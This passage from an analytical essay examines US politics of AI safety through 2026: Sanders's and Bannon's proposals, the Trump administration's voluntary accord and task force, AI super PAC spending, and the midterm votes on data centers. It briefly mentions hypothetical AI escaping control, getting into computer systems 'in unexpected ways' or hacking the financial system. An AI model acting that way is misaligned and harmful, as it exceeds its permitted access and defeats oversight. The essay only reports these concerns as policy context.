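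Bannon spoke next, saying "We're not doomers" before attacking the executives' arrogance. He wanted the United States to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. He also demanded that AI labs remove all Chinese nationals and send them back to China. He and Sanders also disagreed about the method. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) quotes Bannon as saying that slowing AI down "would have to be executive action", because Congress would take too long.

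| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would have to act | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Sanders's data center bill, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centers | Congress | When Congress has passed the required protections |
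| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Release of powerful models without approval | The president | Model by model, after testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and advanced development for a time | Congress | The pause ends once rules are in place, but the ban is permanent |

The Humans First letter and Sanders's second bill agree on one substantial point, that the government should approve powerful models before companies release them. Both camps would also use export controls, Sanders to enforce a worldwide ban and Bannon to keep China behind. This is more common ground than the speeches in September suggested. But the two men have not united behind any single bill, and Bannon prefers to work through a president who, the day before the summit, called talk of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

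The disagreement over China is the hardest to work around. The policies Bannon wants would cut much of the contact that American and Chinese specialists need to figure out how to verify a treaty. Expelling Chinese researchers would also remove people who work on safety, which seems at odds with concern about catastrophic risk. Sanders wants AI executives to stop funding super PACs that oppose candidates who favor regulation. That might make safety laws easier to pass, but it is mainly an argument about money in politics.

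### Conviction and advantage

Sanders has attacked billionaires for decades, and AI fits that argument. The issue also helps the progressive wing stand out. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that likely 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans. But he didn't need to talk about human extinction for either purpose. Jobs and electricity bills would have been enough, and the talk of extinction has brought accusations of alarmism. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports him saying he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. At 85, he is unlikely to run for president again. He seems to believe what he says about catastrophe, though he began to stress it when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and the claim had become less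 embarrassing to make.

Bannon's record is fairly consistent. Allen covered AI and transhumanism on *War Room* for years, and Bannon signed the 2025 statement and the May letter and appeared at the summit. He has also contradicted Trump, whose supporters make up his audience. But the Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* reports that he had been at odds with Trump several times in the second term, so one more quarrel may not have hurt him much. A campaign against AI companies also gives him a faction to lead and weakens his rivals. He has fought Musk and other tech executives for influence over Trump since they clashed over visas for skilled foreign workers in late 2024, and he told Blaze Media that he expected AI to dominate the 2026 elections. He may be sincere, but he would have good reason to fight these companies even if he thought their products were harmless.

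Bannon is also less careful with facts than a scientific cause requires. Blaze Media says he readily tells reporters that AI is draining aquifers, although it puts data centers' share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2%, much of it for ordinary internet services. The article's writer co-founded an AI company and has an interest in the matter. Even so, researchers who share a platform with Bannon risk having to answer for his claims.

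Hawley investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general in 2017 and has worked with Blumenthal on AI since 2023, well before the subject was popular with Republican voters. He has repeatedly called for some form of outside scrutiny of advanced models. An ambitious senator can still benefit from a distinctive position, especially one that combines religious conservatism with hostility to big companies. His several years of joint legislation with a Democrat seem to be better evidence of conviction, since they do little for him in a Republican primary.

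There is less evidence of how strongly Greene felt about AI. She opposed the moratorium on state laws only after she had voted for it. Her break with Trump in November 2025 was mostly about the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so it is weak evidence of her concern about AI, even though it looks like a large sacrifice.

### How safety groups and Congress responded

Safety advocates joined these campaigns more readily than they endorsed the politicians' programs. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, both signed the Humans First letter. Steinhauser later said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he declined to endorse their ban and called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal on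 AI, which put him closer to Sanders than to Bannon on China.

Some people inside the industry went further and endorsed Sanders's bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also supported the bill, speaking for himself. The bill therefore had some expert support, but the views of two employees are not enough to establish what most researchers thought of a permanent ban.

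More modest requests attracted wider coalitions. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House in early September to publish its voluntary AI security framework. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders that month to speed up existing AI oversight bills. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause the day after the summit.

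Neither of Sanders's bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI measure closest to a House vote on the day of the summit was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills and would not address loss of control. Sanders and Casar had said that Democrats should make the superintelligence ban a top priority if they won Congress. Democrats won, but on December 1 Lau and colleagues still found it unclear what form AI legislation would take.

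## The Trump administration's treatment of AI safety

The bills from Sanders, Hawley and Trahan would all have needed President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Before the bills were written, Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

### From Biden's order to the quarrel with Anthropic

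Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies building the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Only the first provision addressed catastrophic risk, but both were in the same order, and arguments about equity had already divided the parties over state AI bills. Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

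Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's administration had set up the institute to test advanced models.

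In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order did not concern catastrophic risk, but AI companies use "safety" both for stopping a model from helping to build a weapon and for stopping it from insulting people, so a campaign against the second kind of restriction may have made the first look left-wing too. The same day, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for testing models for national security risks. Leicht thought the plan made progress on some subjects that matter for safety, though less than advocates wanted.

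The charge of self-interest became much more pointed in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening the public into accepting rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Established companies sometimes seek such rules, but the California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most start-ups.

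Sacks attacked safety advocates more often than he attacked people who feared for jobs or children, although people with those fears were usually more hostile to technology. Leicht, writing while Sacks was still in the White House, thought this was partly because safety advocates had no allies among Republican politicians. Leicht argued that if Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or mental health, powerful Republicans would have questioned his influence on the president. Leicht also blamed old quarrels within Silicon Valley and some hasty political alliances by the safety movement. Hawley had introduced his testing bill by then, but Leicht treated such bills as self-promotion that might not survive the move from Congress to government.

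The conflict with Anthropic reached the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". His words turned a dispute over the terms of a military contract into a partisan one, although a Republican who distrusts government surveillance could easily have taken Anthropic's side.

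### Voluntary review in June, a "hoax" in September

The administration then moved toward the safety advocates for a while. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models so that the government could review them for security risks. Trump had earlier abolished Biden's reporting requirement, which was similar but mandatory.

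Trump's tone changed in September. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day, Trump called demands for regulation "treasonous" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On Monday he published six posts on the subject, and Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* notes that stock markets were falling as anxiety about AI spread. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he repeatedly called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a hoax. He also accused people who wanted a slowdown of a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

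Several of Trump's posts linked the warning about AI to Democrats. NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* quotes one in which he grouped it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments and wrote, "These are all Radical Left Dumocrats". Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reproduces another, in which he claimed that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change and would turn out to be working against American interests.

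But the warning he was answering came from the heads of three AI companies, and one of them, Musk, had spent more than anyone else to get Trump elected in 2024. A Republican voter might well have accepted a warning about AI from Musk. In Zaller's model, she would be more likely to reject the same warning after her party's leader told her it came from Democrats.

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder interpretation the day after the posts, saying Trump was only calling the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years a hoax. That would leave room to worry about smaller dangers, but it doesn't fit Trump's words very well. In a post quoted by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump applied the word "hoax" to AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad".

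Trump took the same position on international restrictions. According to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI*, an effort to draft a global agreement on restricting AI was gaining support before Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, but Trump rejected it as a "globalist scheme of control". Gold (2026) wrote in *View* that the White House was isolated and that even Xi's position contrasted with its own.

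### The accord and the task force

On September 29, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Anthropic, which he had called radical and woke in February. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

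Soon after the accord, on October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks the group had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Trump also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a hoax.

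On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of independent board members should have met to review compliance. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". This addresses part of what researchers mean by loss of control, although the administration avoids the phrase.

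So several safety measures survived under the headings of security and corporate responsibility. Testing before release, outside audits and incident reporting are all in the FRONTIER Act or its June draft, and by December Trump had asked companies for a version of each. The June draft would have backed these measures with government-licensed auditors and fines, but under the accord the companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that Bullock criticized in Illinois. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left open the possibility of future regulation, but that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

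The government's own testing office was in poor shape to check the companies' work. By autumn it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* recounts that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The office had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. (Trahan's office had given a figure of $15 million.)

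Former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, but outsiders will struggle to detect interference as long as the center publishes nothing.

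### "Super Intelligence"

Trump announced the accord together with a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Previty's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that by early November he had also vowed to ban the term "AI" officially. In a post on November 28, Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* still used the old term and insisted, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!"

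The new name creates a problem for safety advocates, because Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. In the week of the midterm elections, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", by which he meant that he supported the AI industry. If the name catches on, a ban on superintelligence could sound like a ban on every chatbot. None of the coverage shows that Trump intended this, and his posts suggest that he just likes the word "super".

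### The administration's reasons

Trump and Vance make a serious argument that if the United States slows AI development and China does not, Americans could lose their military and economic lead and still face the dangers of advanced AI, built by a government they cannot regulate. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, grants that once the administration treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. The White House also credits its open communication with technology executives with widening the American lead.

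The economic argument against regulation is that its costs are immediate, while the catastrophe may never come. Trump calls AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and the fall in the markets after Amodei's appeal gave him some evidence of how much now depends on AI. He is also wary of regulation because he distrusts regulators. Nobody yet knows which tests would reveal a dangerous model, so a law could require the wrong ones and protect the companies that helped to write it, and it would be harder to correct than a voluntary agreement.

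The administration's conduct undercuts the argument about China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. A government that put staying ahead of China first would probably have acted differently. Economic growth, and Nvidia's place in it, explains these decisions better.

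### What dissenting Republicans and reporters think

Many of Trump's supporters think he has had bad advice. Amy Kremer of Humans First told the Financial Times that the president "has some bad people in his ear". Other conservatives pointed to Sacks and Huang. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought Trump was mainly worried about the financial damage if AI investment slowed. Steinhauser also said senior officials, including Bessent, "get it" and were encouraging the president to adopt safeguards. One group had tried to make the danger personal by telling Trump that an advanced AI could hack the financial system and wipe out his family's fortune.

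The New Republic suggests a different reason, his finances. His 2026 disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. The shares give him a motive, but if he sincerely believed in the industry, he would have the same policy and would also buy them.

The best-known Republican warning came from Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio. Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 15 that Fabrizio had sent Republican candidates a memo on how to talk about data centers. He called "unqualified support" for building more "a losing position". He advised candidates to stress the conditions they would place on development and to avoid "treating local concerns as uninformed". Trump had recently called people who block data centers "backwards and poor".

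A candidate could follow all of Fabrizio's advice on data centers without mentioning catastrophic risk. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, took roughly this approach. Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers* quotes him saying that data centers should supply their own power and stay away from places that don't want them. This is displacement again, because it responds to voters' complaint about electricity bills but leaves the rules on testing unchanged. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, went further and called for slower AI development and stricter guardrails, even though Trump had endorsed him.

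Rogers's position also fits poorly with Leicht's theory. If safety advocates were a convenient target because they had no Republican allies, attacking them should have become riskier as Bannon, Rogers and others took up the concern. Yet Trump's attacks in September 2026 were harsher than anything Sacks had said a year before. Leicht's explanation seems to fit Sacks, an adviser who depended on the party's goodwill, better than it fits Trump, who leads the party. The election did not change Trump's mind either. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* reports that he blamed the Democrats' victory for a steep fall in the stock market and called leaders who turned AI away "foolish".

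### Whether Democrats adopted the cause first

Republican leaders turned against AI safety rules before most Democrats had made catastrophic risk a priority. Vance spoke in Paris 19 months before Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence, and Sacks attacked Anthropic when Sanders was still talking mostly about jobs. The Democratic proposals of 2026 therefore cannot have caused the hostility, though they may have increased it.

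Biden's order is a more plausible cause, since Republicans attacked it as left-wing within nine months. But they already disliked regulation and might have opposed the same rules from anyone. Trump's June order gives some support to the first explanation, because he was willing to request testing of new models once the request was his own and was presented as a security measure, although he left out the legal obligation.

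By 2026, some Republicans also saw an advantage in linking Democrats to opposition to the AI industry. In August, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns warned AI companies in a private memo that the party could lose a seat in Ohio because of data centers. The memo also suggested that Republicans gain when voters hear that Democratic opposition to data centers will let China win the AI race. Hours after the memo leaked, Fox News ran a segment blaming the "far left" for the opposition, according to *Echoing Senate GOP Memo, Fox Targets 'Far Left' Data Center Opposition*, an article in The National Memo by the progressive watchdog Media Matters. The article acknowledges that the label doesn't fit all critics of data centers, who include right-wing commentators such as Tucker Carlson.

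This complicates the advice that safety advocates should avoid partisan allies. Trump blamed Democrats for a warning that came from executives, so avoiding Democrats would not have protected the executives from being labeled partisan. It might have made the label less believable, though, which could matter with Republicans in Congress, some of whom still want safeguards.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP in December that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. According to AP, the framework asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. Trump might sign a bill limited to those goals, but it would not require anyone to test a model for catastrophic risk.

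## AI money and AI risk in the 2026 midterm elections

### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025, a month after the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. The network includes Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026 the network added Building the Future, which backs candidates who favor data centers.

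The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its critics and reward its friends in both parties. This bipartisan approach annoyed the White House. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking, who called it "a slap in the face" that the network had hired a former aide to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

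A few months later, Brad Carson of ARI set up a rival network, Public First, which he runs with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, describes its supporters as people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and who want both parties to take up the issue. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company ruled out using its money on elections, though a gift like this frees a group's other funds for that purpose. Anthropic's role also made Sacks's charge of regulatory capture easier to believe, because the company was helping to fund a campaign for rules that might benefit it.

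Two smaller groups had a more partisan aim than Public First, which was trying to keep the issue from belonging to one party. AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance, which started in June 2026. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. According to Gage, both groups want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

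Published totals for all this spending differ widely:

| What the figure counts | Industry side | Side favoring regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Each network's own total | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | More than $63 million (Public First) |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from filings up to November 6 | $27.9 million (all industry groups) | $44.4 million (all groups, including the two smaller ones) |
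| The same kind of spending, in another count of the filings | $37.3 million (Leading the Future) | Not part of this count |

The first row comes from NDTV Profit, the second from Gage, who used a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer, and the third from Citation Needed. The networks' own totals are higher, probably because they include money that the other two rows leave out. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First passed $3 million to another committee. The two counts of federal filings are harder to reconcile, but late spending explains some of the gap. For one Senate candidate, whom the network supported heavily in the final weeks, Citation Needed lists $5.2 million and Transformer lists $3.2 million.

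Citation Needed's breakdown also shows that the industry-funded Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It spent another $8.2 million attacking candidates, nearly all of it against one candidate.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The version the legislature passed required large AI developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Few American politicians had done more about catastrophic risk from AI. In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, and in November Leading the Future made him its first target.

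One of its first television ads accused Bores of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would crush innovation and eliminate New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, were backing him. Popular Information found this claim inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety, and Bankman-Fried had given money to groups in that movement before his arrest.

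The attack initially seemed to help him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that Bores had been far behind in a crowded field and could now campaign as the industry's first enemy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved.

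Public First spent about $15 million defending Bores, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news site's account of a Politico investigation, reports $19 million for everyone on Bores's side, which probably includes allied groups, such as one partly funded by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. By all of these estimates, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future.

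Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher. A lack of money doesn't explain the defeat, and neither does hostility to AI regulation, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The ads may have lost Bores the seat, or the attention they brought may have lifted a minor candidate to second place, but there is no way to test either explanation.

Leading the Future could benefit from the result without changing voters' minds about AI, because it also wanted other legislators to hesitate before writing a law like the RAISE Act. But a legislator watching this race would have learned that writing such a law attracts millions of dollars in attack ads and even more money in support.

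The victory also drove away some of the network's donors. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Sledge concludes that the Bores race may have forced the industry to operate less publicly. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports a different explanation from Leading the Future, which thought its money did more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

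### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and flipped more than 40 House seats. The Leading the Future and Public First networks both claimed success. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of the 17 Public First supported.

These records mostly reflect which races each network entered. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake reached a success rate of about 92% by winning all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put much of its general election money into safe seats. Gage found that it lost all three competitive general election races it entered.

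The largest of the three was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The network spent about $4.8 million, by most press accounts, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andrews's technology agenda was about protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Graham's defeat is therefore evidence that an association with data centers can hurt a candidate in a bad year for her party, but it is weak evidence about whether voters want AI companies to test their models.

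The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both worked on their states' AI laws. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If support for AI safety had moved many votes, more of these Republicans should have won. The national swing against their party seems to have mattered much more. The network wanted allies in both parties but gained them mainly among Democrats.

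Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim that all 11 of their targets had lost, but both groups had targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the total was ten people. Nine were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. That wave can't explain the loss of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against him, but one such case isn't enough to show that the strategy works.

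Some winning candidates may also disappoint the AI industry donors who backed them. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds, a Republican, become governor of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

### What the exit poll can show

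Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. MeriTalk reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said this. Two-thirds of voters also said AI would do society more harm than good.

The 56% figure covers two subjects, so a retired voter angry about her electricity bill and a programmer afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer. Voters can also call something a major factor without ranking it above everything else. Days before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

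Republicans also had more ordinary reasons to lose. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Popular Information had cited a Gallup poll in which only 32% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of the economy. Some Democrats may have named AI because their candidates kept talking about it, and Lenz's work suggests that opinions voters adopt from politicians have little effect on votes. If most of the 39% of Republicans who called AI important still voted Republican, the issue did not change those voters' choice of party.

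The Ohio Senate race is probably the best evidence that opposition to data centers affected a result. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, built his campaign around data centers, called his opponent, Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45% in a state that Trump had carried three times. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an Ohio Northern University poll in which 55% of the state's adults opposed building data centers in their communities. But Keith Durkin, a professor at the university, cautioned against drawing a direct link between the issue and the result. Brown had also held Ohio's other Senate seat for years, so many voters already knew him.

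### Data centers in place of catastrophic risk

Ynet credits the safety campaign's success to strategists who turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children's safety online, and noisy data centers that use a lot of power next to people's homes. No Democratic campaign ad mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024. In the 2026 cycle, 659 did, and 387 ads attacked the big technology companies directly.

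The industry's side avoided AI in its advertising too. An early Leading the Future ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump Conservative" and mentioned investing in American technology to defeat China, but not AI. Voters could therefore see many ads from a fight over AI regulation without learning what the two sides disagreed about.

Some candidates talked about catastrophe. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology executives were building bunkers while warning that their own product might cause human extinction. Rutinel made his record on AI laws central to his campaign. But Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of Public First's top beneficiaries, promised first to regulate chatbots. She also called for federal standards on transparency and accountability, which could cover catastrophic risk but need not.

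The clearest votes on AI-related issues were on local data center measures. In mid-November, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures, 40 of which went against the industry. A consulting firm's later count, reported by FOX 2 Detroit, found that 44 restrictions had passed and one had failed. Twenty-one of those that passed were in Ohio. The one that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement that the town hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. The totals also depend on what counts as a measure, since some trackers include zoning referendums and advisory questions as well as bans.

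In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Isabel Nissley reports that voters worried most about electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) quotes one of the organizers, Angela Huffman of Farm Action, as saying that she does not oppose AI in general. She objected to how the industry treated local communities.

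Limits on data centers could in principle reduce catastrophic risk, because companies need enormous amounts of computing power to train the most capable models. The November measures will probably do little to reduce that risk. Ohio has more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, and most of those with permits will go ahead. Many of the measures apply only to facilities above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or last only for a set period, such as 180 days. A company that loses one site can look for another, possibly abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centers in Malaysia, though it doesn't show that the American votes caused it.

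Restricting computing power is also an imprecise way to reduce AI risk. Companies are building new data centers mainly for AI, but WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that data centers mostly do cloud computing. A town's ban might therefore block a data center that would never have trained an AI model. The industry can also satisfy most of the voters' complaints without reducing the risk from AI. Soon after the election, an industry group published a "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for its own power and use less water.

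Wider limits might have more effect. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the race for governor of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centers. According to Miller and Morris in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, this could threaten Elon Musk's plan for a third Colossus supercomputer near Brownsville. Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment in 2027 against data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, and Sanders has argued that the local votes justify a national ban. A national ban might allow more time for safety research, but a developer could keep running a dangerous model in its existing data centers.

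### What each party took from the election

After the election, Democrats proposed bolder plans for AI than most of their candidates had campaigned on. The day after the vote, Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, wrote that the party's first priority should be "a pause on advanced AI development", along with regulation and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Greg Casar agreed. Ed Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

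Several new members want measures against catastrophic risk. According to MeriTalk, Rutinel proposes mandatory incident reports, independent reviews before major model releases and protection for whistleblowers. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned outspokenly about data centers and wants a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. So even if other issues displace catastrophic risk during a campaign, it can return afterward. A politician who wins on electricity bills can still vote for testing, although the people who elected him for that reason may not mind if he doesn't.

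Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, said members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. He may be right, but the industry has the easier task because it mostly needs to stop bills. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, advised anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Even if Democrats win both chambers, they may accomplish more at first through hearings and investigations, which Trump cannot veto.

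Some Republicans urged their party to change course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Miller and Morris that the party should send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley and keep its distance from Musk, Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Amy Kremer of Humans First thought Republicans had gambled on the AI industry's money and ignored their own voters. Both had campaigned for AI regulation before the election, and the result gave them a new argument for it.

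Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, had less reason to want this conclusion. She told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about AI had turned voters off and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. If Republican candidates come to agree with her, the administration will find it harder to defend its main argument against slowing down. But candidates could also follow Fabrizio's earlier advice, promise cheaper electricity and leave AI testing alone.

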